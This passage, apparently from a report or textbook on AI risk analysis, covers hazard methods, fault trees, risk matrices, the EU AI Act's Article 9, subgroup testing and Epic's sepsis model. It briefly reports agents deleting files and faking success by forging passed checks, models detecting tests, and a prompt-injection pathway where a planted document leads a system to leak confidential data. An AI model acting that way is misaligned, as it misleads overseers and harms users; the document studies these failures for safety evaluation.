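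Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, found less difference. They studied a car system that warns the driver of a collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. One of them had analysed it with STPA and found 22 hazards. Another, who had not seen those results, used FMEA and found 21. Together they had 30 distinct hazards, of which FMEA had missed 11 and STPA eight. (The paper's summary gives nine instead of 11, because two broad hazards from the STPA each cover two from the FMEA.)

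STPA missed eight hazards, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it finds everything the older methods find. It gave a fuller account of causes, such as signals that arrive late. But only one analyst used each method, so no one can separate the effect of the method from that of the person. The two analysts had 11 of 30 hazards in common despite using different methods. The overlap was smaller between the two hospital teams that both used FMEA (17 of about 83). The settings are too different for a close comparison, but the figures suggest that who does the analysis may matter as much as which method they use.

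Neither study tested how well STPA accounts for people, which is the strongest argument for using it on a hospital ward. The students were looking for software requirements. Sulaman and colleagues found no hazards from human error with either method, and suggest that this was because the system involves little human input. The case for using STPA on the sepsis alarm therefore rests more on its logic and on examples like the quiet night than on experiments. A hospital that has the resources for both methods would do well to use them, with different people on each, because each analysis of the car system missed more than a quarter of the known hazards.

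### Why machine-learning teams seldom use such methods

Safety analysis takes time that few software teams have. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews from the summer of 2022 with 30 people at six companies whose work included assessing the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Many of the obstacles they described had little to do with the methods. Companies reward product teams for launching products and researchers for publishing papers, so both may see a risk assessment as a delay. One ethics analyst described the job as "work that can inhibit the bottom line and a product launch."

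Responsibility was also often unclear. A product manager did not know whether researchers or product managers should check that a test data set was representative. Some people who assessed a component had no power to act on what they found, and some companies let teams choose whether to have an ethical review. STPA might help, because a team has to decide who controls what in order to draw the control diagram, but only if someone in authority wants that decided.

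The interviewers also explained FMEA and STPA, using a car tyre and a surgical technique as examples, and asked for reactions. They concluded that both methods could give risk assessment a useful structure but would be difficult to fit into the fast pace of the industry. Each explanation lasted about five minutes, so the participants' reactions were first impressions. The interviews themselves gave better evidence about the obstacles, because the participants knew those from their own work.

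*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that companies building the most capable models, if they have no structured method of hazard analysis, start by assigning one or two people to analyse a single threat. Someone who already works in system safety could learn enough STPA for this within a few weeks. The paper also recommends that developers state in their published safety frameworks which method of hazard analysis they use, so that outsiders could at least see whether they have one.

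### Language models as assistants

Using a language model for part of the analysis can also save time. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, tried this on a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have since far surpassed. With its help, they listed 20 stakeholder groups and 145 possible losses. The model then proposed 1,159 hazards within a few minutes, for less than two dollars, and merged them into 50 with a person supervising.

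Some results were useful, such as the hazard that the chatbot might recommend trails in dangerous conditions or in ecologically sensitive areas. Hong and colleagues say they would not have anticipated this without such a systematic analysis. Others were weaker, such as the lack of a central dashboard for monitoring performance, which is a missing remedy rather than a dangerous state. Even after merging, the list has 50 hazards, at least five times as many as Leveson and Thomas recommend.

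This illustration from a position paper shows that a language model can produce the list quickly and with little effort. To show that the list is good, someone would have to compare it with the work of experienced analysts or with a record of real accidents. Researchers have begun to build tools for such tests, including *SAFARI* (2026), an industrial benchmark for hazard analysis with language models. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) addresses the related problem of how an automated analysis can validate itself. A model that checks its own work may repeat its oversights, so a team would still want a person or a different method to look for omissions.

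On the sepsis ward, a language model could quickly go through the four kinds of unsafe action for every order a clinician can give. It would probably also suggest that staff might rely on the alarm too much. But only people who work there would know the night shift's habits, and they would also have to decide which hazards deserve attention first. STPA gives them limited help, because it links each hazard to the losses it could cause but has no step for estimating likelihood.

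## Estimating risk and deciding what is acceptable

To estimate how likely a particular harm is, engineers often draw a *fault tree*, a diagram of the combinations of events that lead to it. If they have a probability for each event, they can calculate the probability of the harm.

### Fault trees

The harm at the top of the tree is the *top event*. Analysts work down from it, asking at each level what would have to happen, until they reach *basic events* that they do not break down further. Gates connect the levels. An AND gate's output occurs only if all its inputs occur, and an OR gate's output occurs if at least one of them does.

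For the sepsis alarm, let the top event be that an infant's sepsis goes untreated. This happens if no alarm sounds and the clinician also fails to notice the infection, so an AND gate joins these two events. No alarm sounds if the model misses the infection or the data feed fails, so an OR gate joins those. Suppose that the model misses an infection with a probability of 0.10, the feed fails with a probability of 0.01, and the clinician fails to notice with a probability of 0.20 (all three numbers are illustrative). Then:

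P(no alarm) = 1 − (1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.01) = 0.109

P(untreated) = 0.109 × 0.20 = 0.0218

About 2.2% of infected infants would go untreated.

The tree is useful even without the numbers. *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis* explains that a *minimal cut set* is a smallest combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. This tree has two: the model misses the infection and the clinician fails to notice, or the feed fails and the clinician fails to notice. No single failure is enough, but the clinician's failure to notice is in both sets. Halving the clinician's failure rate would therefore halve the risk, to 1.1%, whereas a perfect data feed would only reduce it to 2.0%.

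### Safeguards that fail together

Multiplying 0.109 by 0.20 assumes that clinicians are just as watchful when the alarm is silent as they would be without it. On the quiet night, the silence itself made the nurse less watchful. The correct formula is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

and P(B given A) equals P(B) only if the two events are independent. If clinicians miss half of the infections for which no alarm sounds, the risk is 0.109 × 0.50 = 0.0545, or about 5.5%. That is two and a half times the first result, although no component has become less reliable. A hospital that measured its clinicians before installing the alarm would have found the 20%, and could not have found the 50% until the alarm had changed their habits.

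A miss rate of 10% is also optimistic. In the published simulation, up to 53% of infected infants set off no alarm before a doctor suspected sepsis. The table shows the share of infections that would go untreated at each miss rate.

| Infections the model misses | Clinicians miss 20% when no alarm sounds | Clinicians miss 50% when no alarm sounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2% | 5.5% |
| 53% | 10.7% | 26.7% |

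If clinicians on a ward without an alarm would miss 20%, the last figure means that more infants go untreated with the alarm than without it. This is true even though the tree counts every infant whose alarm sounds as treated, which biases the result in the alarm's favour.

Safeguards can also fail together because of a shared cause. Suppose the data feed and bedside screens run on the same network, and clinicians don't notice when it fails. The network failure is then a cut set by itself, and the total rises from 2.2% to 3.0%. Analysts can account for this by drawing the shared cause as a separate event.

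Shared difficulty is harder to see. Suppose half of the infected infants have obvious signs and half have faint ones. The model misses 2% of the obvious cases and 18% of the faint ones, and clinicians miss 5% and 35%. The average miss rates are still 10% and 20%, which multiply to 2%. But the model and clinicians both miss the same 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.18 × 0.35 = 3.2% of infections, even if clinicians never look at the alarm, because the faint cases are hard for both.

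### Risk assessment for general-purpose AI

*Probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA) combines fault trees with event trees, which run forward from a starting event through the success or failure of each safeguard. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) traces its first large-scale use to a 1975 US Nuclear Regulatory Commission study of nuclear reactors. NASA was slower to adopt it. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave such a low probability of mission success that it discouraged the agency from making more, and NASA relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until after the 1986 Challenger accident.

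Engineers can estimate the risk of a power cut from the failure rates of generators, lines and transformers. A large neural network has no comparable parts with known failure rates, and a system that can write, program and use tools can fail in ways nobody has listed. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) therefore changes both how assessors find hazards and how they express their risk estimates.

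Assessors sample hazards by going through four kinds of system *aspect*. These are the system's capabilities, such as planning; its knowledge of risky subjects, such as biology; its *affordances*, meaning the tools, access and surroundings that allow it to act; and the parts of society or nature that it could harm. For each aspect, they imagine the highest level plausible for the system, hold everything else fixed, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They include harm from competence as well as from error, since a model can cause harm by correctly answering a dangerous request. They also consider combinations of aspects. For example, advanced reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged network access could together allow an attack that would be impossible if one of them were missing.

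The assessors then write out a causal pathway for each hazard, working forward from the aspect or backward from the harm. In one example, an AI system can add outside documents to the collection it consults for answers. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions. The system stores it, retrieves it later during a routine query, and sends confidential data to an outsider. Assessors can estimate the probability of each step separately, which is easier than guessing the probability of the whole sequence.

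Assessors choose a band of likelihood and one of six bands of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, rather than exact numbers. An exact probability for an event that has never happened would suggest knowledge that nobody has. But uncertainty grows quickly along a pathway. If each of three steps has a probability somewhere between 1% and 10%, given the steps before it, the probability of the whole pathway lies between one in a million and one in a thousand.

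Wisakanto and colleagues choose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. When team members disagree, they compare their reasons and select the highest reasonable estimate. This precaution is sensible, but it can make the totals too high to weigh fairly against the cost of a remedy. The method's most useful product may be the written record of assumptions and evidence behind each estimate, because other people can check it.

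### What risk models still cannot do

Jackson and colleagues report on a workshop where 22 experts discussed models of catastrophic risk from AI, mainly its misuse in cyberattacks and making weapons. The experts did not agree on how to structure these models. Some risks may suit fault trees, while others may need *Bayesian networks*, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that influence it. If two groups model the same scenario with different structures, their results are hard to compare.

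Dependence between uncertain quantities is also a problem. Increasing the number of quantities in a model from five to ten raises the number of pairs that might be related from ten to 45. Most current models assume that the quantities are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is "rarely justified". For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection.

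Most models also describe a single moment, but attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, had already argued that conventional PRA is generally unjustified for terrorism because terrorists gather information and compare ways to attack before deciding. Unlike the probability that a sensor clip slips on a ward, the probability that an attacker tries one route depends on how well the defenders guard the others.

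No model covers every scenario, so many estimates are minimums. The sepsis tree, for example, leaves out the case where a blood sample never reaches the laboratory. An incomplete model can still help compare remedies, but it cannot show that the total risk is below a limit. Adding detail does not necessarily help, because each new branch needs data. Workshop participants warned that detail without good data gives a false sense of accuracy.

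The most basic difficulty is validating models of AI risk. Insurers can check a flood model against records of floods, but the catastrophes in these models have not happened. Analysts can test how much the result changes when they vary each assumption, or check single steps by experiment, for example by measuring how much a chatbot helps novice hackers. They can also build several models and compare the results. Two models may give very different estimates of the expected damage and still rank the same remedy first, which may be all that decision-makers need to know.

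### Where the probabilities come from

Assessors have three main sources for their numbers: tests, incident records and expert judgement.

Tests of general-purpose AI mostly show whether a capability exists and provide little evidence of how often someone will use it to do harm. They can also underestimate what a model can do, because failing to get a model to do something does not prove that it can't. Jackson and colleagues list further problems, including developers who tune their models to the test, tests that have become too easy to show differences between models, and models that detect when they are being tested. No clinicians took part in the sepsis simulation, so it provides no figure for the clinician's branch of the tree.

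Incident records describe real events but leave many out. Shebl and colleagues cited a comparison in which hospital reporting systems recorded about 6% of adverse events. At that rate, three reports in a year would represent about 50 events. The share that staff report probably varies with the type of event, so dividing every count by 0.06 would not give reliable estimates.

An analyst also needs to choose the right denominator. Anthropic's four incidents were among 141,000 test transcripts, or about one in 35,000. But a model could reach a real company only in runs with an open internet connection, and the rate among those runs may have been much higher. An analyst needs that rate to estimate what happens when isolation fails.

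Serious events may also be too rare to show whether staff have become less watchful. A ward with about 25 infected infants a year, as in the sepsis study, would expect about 0.5 untreated infections a year if the risk were 2.2%, and about 1.4 if it were 5.5%. One case in a year would be unsurprising at either risk, so the ward could go for years without detecting a change. It would learn sooner by recording how long every infected infant without an alarm waited for a blood culture.

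For AI misuse, Jackson and colleagues add that incident records seldom show which tools an attacker used or whether AI made a difference. Estimates of the damage also vary greatly between sources.

Expert judgement can fill gaps in the data, but it is expensive and open to bias, and experts struggle when they have no data to start from. Few people know both AI and the field at risk. Even on familiar work, the hospital teams in Shebl's study expected most failures to occur roughly twelve times as often as staff who had reported similar incidents did.

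Some researchers ask language models to take the role of experts and estimate risk. The models' estimates can agree closely with those of people, but different models can give inconsistent answers, and they tend to favour situations that are common in their training data. Using an AI system to estimate the danger of similar systems is also circular, and a capable model might bias its answers if it recognised the purpose of the questions. Such estimates take little effort to collect, so they are worth having, but someone should check them against real outcomes wherever these exist.

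### How a risk matrix can rank risks wrongly

Instead of calculating risk, many organisations use a *risk matrix*, a grid of likelihood against severity in which each cell has a rating, often shown as a traffic-light colour. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) attributes their popularity to their simplicity and long use. But Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found little research on whether they improve decisions, and showed that they can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

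An illustrative matrix for the sepsis ward shows how this happens. It counts a yearly probability from 1% to 10% as medium and anything above that as high, and it counts a total of 10 to 100 hours of delayed treatment as medium severity. A fault with a 9% probability and 90 hours of delay is medium on both scales, so it gets a medium rating. A fault with an 11% probability and 12 hours of delay is high on probability and medium on severity, so it gets a high rating. The matrix ranks the second fault higher even though its expected delay is 0.11 × 12 = 1.3 hours, about a sixth of the first fault's 0.09 × 90 = 8.1 hours.

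Such errors become systematic when frequent events tend to be mild and severe ones rare, as is often the case in a hospital. Suppose a matrix has two rows and two columns, likelihood and severity run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. Suppose also that the two values add up to 0.75 for every risk. A risk with values of 0.35 and 0.40 gets a low rating because both are low, but their product is 0.14. A risk with values of 0.60 and 0.15 gets a medium rating because one is high, although their product is only 0.09. In fact, every risk rated medium is smaller than every risk rated low. Tossing a coin would rank these risks more accurately, which is why Cox warns that matrices can be "worse than useless" for them.

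Redesigning a risk matrix helps people read it only slightly better. Researchers at the University of Cambridge's Winton Centre asked members of the public which risks were worse according to the numbers. The centre's *The Risk Matrix* reports that people answered 11 of 18 questions correctly with a redesigned matrix whose cells grow larger as the risk increases. If each question offered two risks, guessing would have produced about nine correct answers. The British government used this matrix shape in its 2020 National Risk Register.

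A matrix has much the same weakness as the risk priority number, because its categories hide how far apart the risks are. The bands that Wisakanto and colleagues use still have this problem to some degree. If each band covers a factor of ten, two risks in the same cell can differ by a factor of almost 100. Such bands may be good enough to separate trivial risks from catastrophic ones when nobody has better numbers. A ward that can estimate probabilities and hours of delay should multiply them instead of using a colour-coded matrix.

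### What Article 9 demands

Once a risk has been calculated, someone must still judge whether it is acceptable. For high-risk systems, Article 9 of the AI Act makes this judgement part of a legal duty on the *provider*, the company or body that develops the system or markets it under its own name. The current wording, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires the provider to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when the system is used as intended. It must also estimate the risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse and evaluate any others that appear in data collected after release. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

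CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard, says that misuse can be unintentional and includes any use outside the intended purpose that can result from foreseeable human behaviour. If the instructions for the sepsis alarm say that silence does not rule out an infection, a nurse who treats silence as reassurance is misusing it. Anyone who has worked on a ward could foresee this, so the provider would have to address the risk.

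Article 9 also sets an order of preference among remedies. The provider should first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. For risks that it cannot eliminate, it should add controls where appropriate. It must also give users the information they need and, where appropriate, training. For the sepsis alarm, the provider would first make sure that the screen never shows "no alarms" when there is no score. It could then add a reminder to order a culture for any infant with symptoms. A warning in the manual could not replace either measure, because a tired nurse may not remember it.

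After these measures, the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must both be "judged to be acceptable". Before release, the provider must test the system against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance. With a limit of 3% for untreated infections, the sepsis alarm would pass if the safeguards were independent (2.2%) but fail if clinicians were less watchful (5.5%). The decision would then depend on an assumption about clinicians' behaviour, which the provider cannot check by testing the model alone.

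### Who decides what is acceptable

The Act does not set an acceptable level of risk. By contrast, Wisakanto and colleagues note that some aviation requirements limit catastrophic failures to fewer than one in a billion flight hours. The draft AI standard requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". In practice, the provider's management would choose the limit, and regulators or courts could later question that choice.

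The standard is also unfinished. Germany's standards body, DIN, held a public consultation on it until 11 November 2026, according to its *AI Risk Management* (2026). Once the European Union formally adopts such a standard, a system that conforms to it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. By October 2026 only one AI standard, on quality management, had been published in this form, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). In November, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency about how standards bodies write these rules, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

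Risk can be judged acceptable under several principles, and the choice of principle affects what a provider has to pay for. Suppose the sepsis ward has 25 infected infants a year and can buy two remedies, each at an illustrative cost of €60,000 a year. Extra checks by a second nurse would restore the clinicians' watchfulness and reduce the share of infections left untreated from 5.5% to 2.2%. That would prevent about 0.8 untreated infections a year, at about €73,000 for each one prevented. A backup data feed would then reduce the share from 2.2% to 2.0%, preventing about 0.045 a year at about €1.3 million each.

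A rule to reduce risk *as far as possible* would require the ward to adopt both remedies. Under a *cost–benefit* rule, the ward would adopt a remedy only if the harm it prevented was worth more than its cost, so it would probably fund the nurse but not the backup feed. A common compromise is to make risk *as low as reasonably practicable*. In Britain, this usually means that a remedy is required unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, so the need for the backup feed would be debatable.

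The Commission's 2021 proposal would have required providers to reduce risks as far as possible. The final law dropped that phrase but still requires design measures "as far as technically feasible", and legal scholars disagree about which principle now applies. Some favour a cost–benefit reading because the Act also aims to support innovation. Critics of that reading point out that nobody has a sound way to price a violation of privacy or unfair treatment. A total can also hide who bears the risk. If most of the untreated infants were among the most premature, the average risk for the ward could be acceptable while the risk to that group was not.

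Another principle is to weigh the remaining risk against the system's benefits. European law on medical devices already does this, and Article 9 of the AI Act allows providers to combine its procedures with those required by other EU laws. Scholars disagree about whether the Act itself permits such a comparison. The comparison would be useful for the sepsis alarm. If the alarm left 26.7% of infections untreated on a ward where clinicians would miss only 20% without it, it would be unacceptable however little it cost.

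Whichever principle applies, a provider could still choose the measure that makes its system look best. After an accident, people tend to overestimate how predictable it was, so a reasonable decision may look careless in court. Recording the limit and the reasons for it in a dated document before the first test gives some protection against both problems.

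## Testing a model for inputs on which it fails

An average error rate can hide a much higher error rate in a small group. Suppose a model is right in 95% of all cases, but in only 60% of cases from a group that makes up 5% of the total (illustrative numbers). Its accuracy on everyone else is then (0.95 − 0.05 × 0.60) / 0.95, or nearly 97%. The model makes errors in 5% of all cases, and the small group accounts for 0.05 × 0.40 = 2% of all cases, so 5% of the people bear 40% of the errors. A hospital that used the average in its fault tree would badly underestimate the risk to that group.

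### Known subgroups

To find inputs on which a model fails, testers can divide the test cases into groups, such as age bands or wards, and calculate the results for each. The National Academies describe a thorough version for safety-critical systems. Engineers list the situations in which the system will operate and set a lower permitted error rate where an error would do more harm. A separate team then collects its own test data and checks the system in every situation.

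Such a breakdown revealed a weakness in a sepsis model for adults sold by the US software company Epic Systems. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the model on 198,494 hospital visits and found an AUC of 0.89. But 68% of the visits were by emergency patients who went home without being admitted, and very few of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for about three quarters of the sepsis cases, the AUC was only 0.75. The overall figure was higher largely because it included many easy comparisons between very ill people and people who soon went home.

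The choice of measure also affects which weak points a test finds. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the same product in three hospitals near Boston. With one alarm threshold for all patients, it caught 62% of sepsis cases overall but only 35% of cases in patients under 34. Yet the AUC was 0.87 for these younger patients and 0.75 for those over 69. Young patients with sepsis usually scored higher than young patients without it, but often not high enough to set off the alarm. An auditor who checked only the AUC would have flagged the oldest group and missed the low detection rate in the youngest.

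Only 54 of the younger patients had sepsis, so the true share caught could plausibly lie anywhere between about 24% and 49%. Subgroup tests often have this problem because the groups are small. Splitting the preterm study's 292 infected infants by five bands of gestational age, two sexes and two kinds of breathing support would have produced 20 groups averaging about 15 infants each. Subgroup testing also misses any group that nobody thought of or recorded.

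### Groups found by a program

*Slice discovery* programs look for such groups automatically. A slice is a set of cases that have something in common. According to *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025), the aim is to find slices that people can interpret and whose average error exceeds the overall average by a chosen margin. The search needs cases with known answers that the model did not train on, because a modern model may make almost no errors on its training data.

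For tabular data, a program such as SliceLine can search combinations of recorded properties, for example "born before 28 weeks, on a ventilator, at night". *VISLIX* (2025) lists several tools of this kind. Photographs and free text often have no recorded properties. *HiBug2* (2025) describes two ways to handle such data. Some programs group failures whose images have similar numerical representations, and a person or another model then describes each group. Others first label every image with attributes and then search the combinations.

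A description added afterwards may have little to do with why the model failed. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using models that first predict named concepts, such as "asymmetry" in a skin lesion, and then base the diagnosis on them. The program changes one concept at a time to see which most affect the diagnosis. It then groups the wrong diagnoses by the values of those concepts and reports the concepts that best characterise each group. The method works only for models built this way, and Konforti and colleagues warn that some groups reflect noise.

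People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a group that looks convincing. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed 15 computer science students sets of photographs in which an image model had often failed to detect an object, such as a train or a giraffe. The students described the kind of photograph they thought the model often failed on. The researchers then measured the model's accuracy on a sample of photographs matching each description, and counted the description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below the average for that object.

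| How the researchers chose the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino, a slice discovery program | 73% |
| PlaneSpot, another such program | 49% |
| Random selection from the model's errors | 35% |

Only Domino did significantly better than random selection. Descriptions that fitted more of the photographs were no more likely to be correct. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because the programs look for errors. A program might collect 20 failures on trains in snow and leave out 200 snowy trains that the model detected. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats automatically found slices as hypotheses for testers to check on all cases that fit the description.

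### Confirmation on fresh data

Another reason to check a weakness is that it may be due to chance. If a program tests 40 unrelated groups, none of which is really worse than average, and each has a 5% chance of looking significantly different, the probability of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95^40, or 87%. Even a real weakness will tend to look larger than it is if the program picked it for being the largest. Testers can correct for this by setting some cases aside before the search and measuring the chosen group again on those.

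*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) looked for the kinds of question on which a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, fails. The model answered 160 questions that each required finding a code in a set of linked tables. The researchers used half of the questions to look for patterns in the errors and the other half to confirm them. They also shuffled the labels recording which questions had which property, to see what chance alone could produce. Overall, the model was wrong on 65% of questions that needed a long chain of look-ups and on 7.5% of the others. The gap was 67 percentage points in the half used for the search and 48 in the other half, so the weakness was real but smaller than it first appeared.

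The procedure confirmed no weak groups in samples from two public benchmarks, but this is poor evidence that there were none. In simulations with samples of similar size, Repantis and colleagues confirmed a true gap of 15 points less than 10% of the time. The gap had to be at least 36 points for them to confirm it about 80% of the time. A standard statistical correction for testing many groups found the same patterns as their shuffling method and produced fewer false findings when no real gaps existed. A hospital could therefore use the standard correction, but it would still need enough cases. For the sepsis alarm, fresh cases could come from infants born after the search or from another hospital. If the team changed the model because of the results, it would need more new cases to test the change.

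### Altered inputs

Testers can sometimes check a model without knowing the right answer to a case, if they know how the answer should change when the input changes. Changing an infant's bed number should leave the sepsis score the same. Replacing an hour of steady oxygen readings with repeated sharp falls should normally raise the score, and deleting the hour should produce a message that data are missing. Such *stress tests* can reveal a model's reliance on irrelevant details. The National Academies suggest changing the backgrounds of images, which would expose a model that recognised bears by the snow behind them.

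The same idea works for AI *agents*, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes tests in 120 scenarios with a fault deliberately added to a tool's response. In one scenario, the tool returned census figures from 2011. Three of the five agents presented these as current, while the other two noticed the year and gave a 2024 figure. Every agent received the same predetermined responses, so the difference must have come from the agents.

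Each test needs someone who knows how the change should affect the score, and on a neonatal ward that would often be a neonatologist. The altered record must also be realistic, since a failure on readings that no infant could produce may not matter. A model can also pass a test when its scores are wrong. If it gives a dangerously low score to an infected infant in bed 4, it will pass the bed-number test as long as it gives the same score when the bed number is changed to 9.

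### Deliberate search by people and programs

In *red teaming*, people or programs try to make a system fail. People can draw on what they know about how others might use or misuse it, while programs can try far more variations. Automated search can now find many failures in AI agents, but someone still has to determine which ones matter.

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that writes new tasks for agents, checks that each task can be solved, and uses a language model to explain why an agent failed. The program then tests the explanation by varying the task. For example, if an agent calculated a total from a spreadsheet but stopped before saving the report, the program might replace the spreadsheet with a database while still asking for a saved file. If there are at least three such tasks and the same error recurs in at least two thirds of them, the program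 attributes the error to the agent's general behaviour. If the error never recurs, the program treats it as specific to the original task.

Across 22 combinations of models and supporting software, Huang and colleagues collected 1,244 failures and grouped them into 536 descriptions. Some agents planned an action without carrying it out, and others transferred a customer to a human and then skipped the closing steps. People who checked a sample of the descriptions accepted 90% of them and correctly rejected 83% of similar but wrong ones. We can learn little from these numbers about how often the agents fail in ordinary use, because the search started from tasks they had already failed. A language model also judged whether an error had recurred, so it could repeat a mistake in the explanation.

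Much of the difficulty is in running the tests. *SpecOps* (2026) reports an automated system that found 164 real bugs in agents that work through ordinary screen interfaces, while test scripts written by a language model found 13. The scripts often failed to communicate with the agent being tested.

Testers can also miss failures if they check only whether an agent completed its task, and not what it did along the way. A safety audit in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found 65 unsafe actions in records of long tasks. None was necessary for the task, and three quarters were irreversible. Some agents deleted files late in a run to free up space, and others faked success by writing placeholder results or forging a passed check.

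### How many clean tests rule out a rare failure

When a search finds nothing, the remaining question is how rare the failure must be. If a system fails with probability p on each independent test, the probability of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

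The approximation holds because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calculates that a bound of 1 in 1,000 needs about 2,995 clean tests. A bound of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000. A single failure among those 30,000 would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 10,000, and a test plan that allowed for one failure would need about 47,000 tests to reach 1 in 10,000.

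The tests also have to be independent and drawn from the conditions of use. Sixty infants monitored for 500 hours each provide 30,000 hourly scores but far fewer independent tests, because scores from the same infant resemble each other. To show with 95% confidence that an alarm misses fewer than 1% of infections, a hospital would need to test it on about 300 infected infants without a single miss. That would take 12 years on a ward with 25 infected infants a year.

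Tests of language models have the same limits. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a set of 520 prompts, the size of the public test AdvBench. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers to 1 in 100 prompts or 1 in 200. If none of the 520 answers is harmful, the odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of about 14, which is strong evidence for the lower one. If the choice is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.3. Kaur concludes that existing tests can be adequate for common harms, but that a fixed test of any feasible size may be too small for very rare and catastrophic ones.

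A skilled search can provide more evidence from fewer attempts. Kaur gives a hypothetical red-teaming procedure that succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. One unsuccessful attack would then be as strong evidence that the model is safe as about 4,400 prompts without a failure would be that its failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. If the procedure succeeded 90% of the time against both models, an unsuccessful attack would not help distinguish them. Testers would therefore have to measure the procedure's success rate against models already known to be safe, which they cannot learn from a published attack success rate. The 3/n bound does not apply to such a search, because the attempts are not a random sample of ordinary use.

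### Epic's sepsis model in other hospitals

The requirement to test under the conditions of use mattered for the first version of Epic's sepsis model, which Epic released in 2018 with a reported AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published an independent test on 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model calculated a score every 15 minutes, and the researchers excluded scores calculated after a clinician had intervened.

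The model's AUC was 0.63. At the alarm threshold the researchers examined, it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%), yet it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case. The model also added little to what clinicians already did, because it identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of the cases.

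University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap in accuracy partly to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic relied on billing codes, which are unreliable labels, and dated the onset of sepsis from when the clinician intervened. Singh considered this definition of little clinical use, but did not call Epic's analysis wrong.

Later studies of the original version supported the Michigan result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering 922,754 patients and found an average AUC of 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. University of Michigan's *Widely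 used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 adults in which the AUC was 0.87 when the researchers counted scores from the whole stay. When they counted only scores from before treatment, the AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, according to Dutta and colleagues. The drop suggests that clues from the doctors' actions had leaked into the inputs.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train further on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems that had done so. The new version had a higher AUC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, though more than 100 healthcare organisations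 still had the old one.

The sites needed very different thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the alarm had to sound at a score of 14 in Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases. The researchers also excluded patients who developed sepsis within an hour and had no blood count yet, for whom the model gives no reliable score. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the alarm caught about 42% of cases there rather than 60%.

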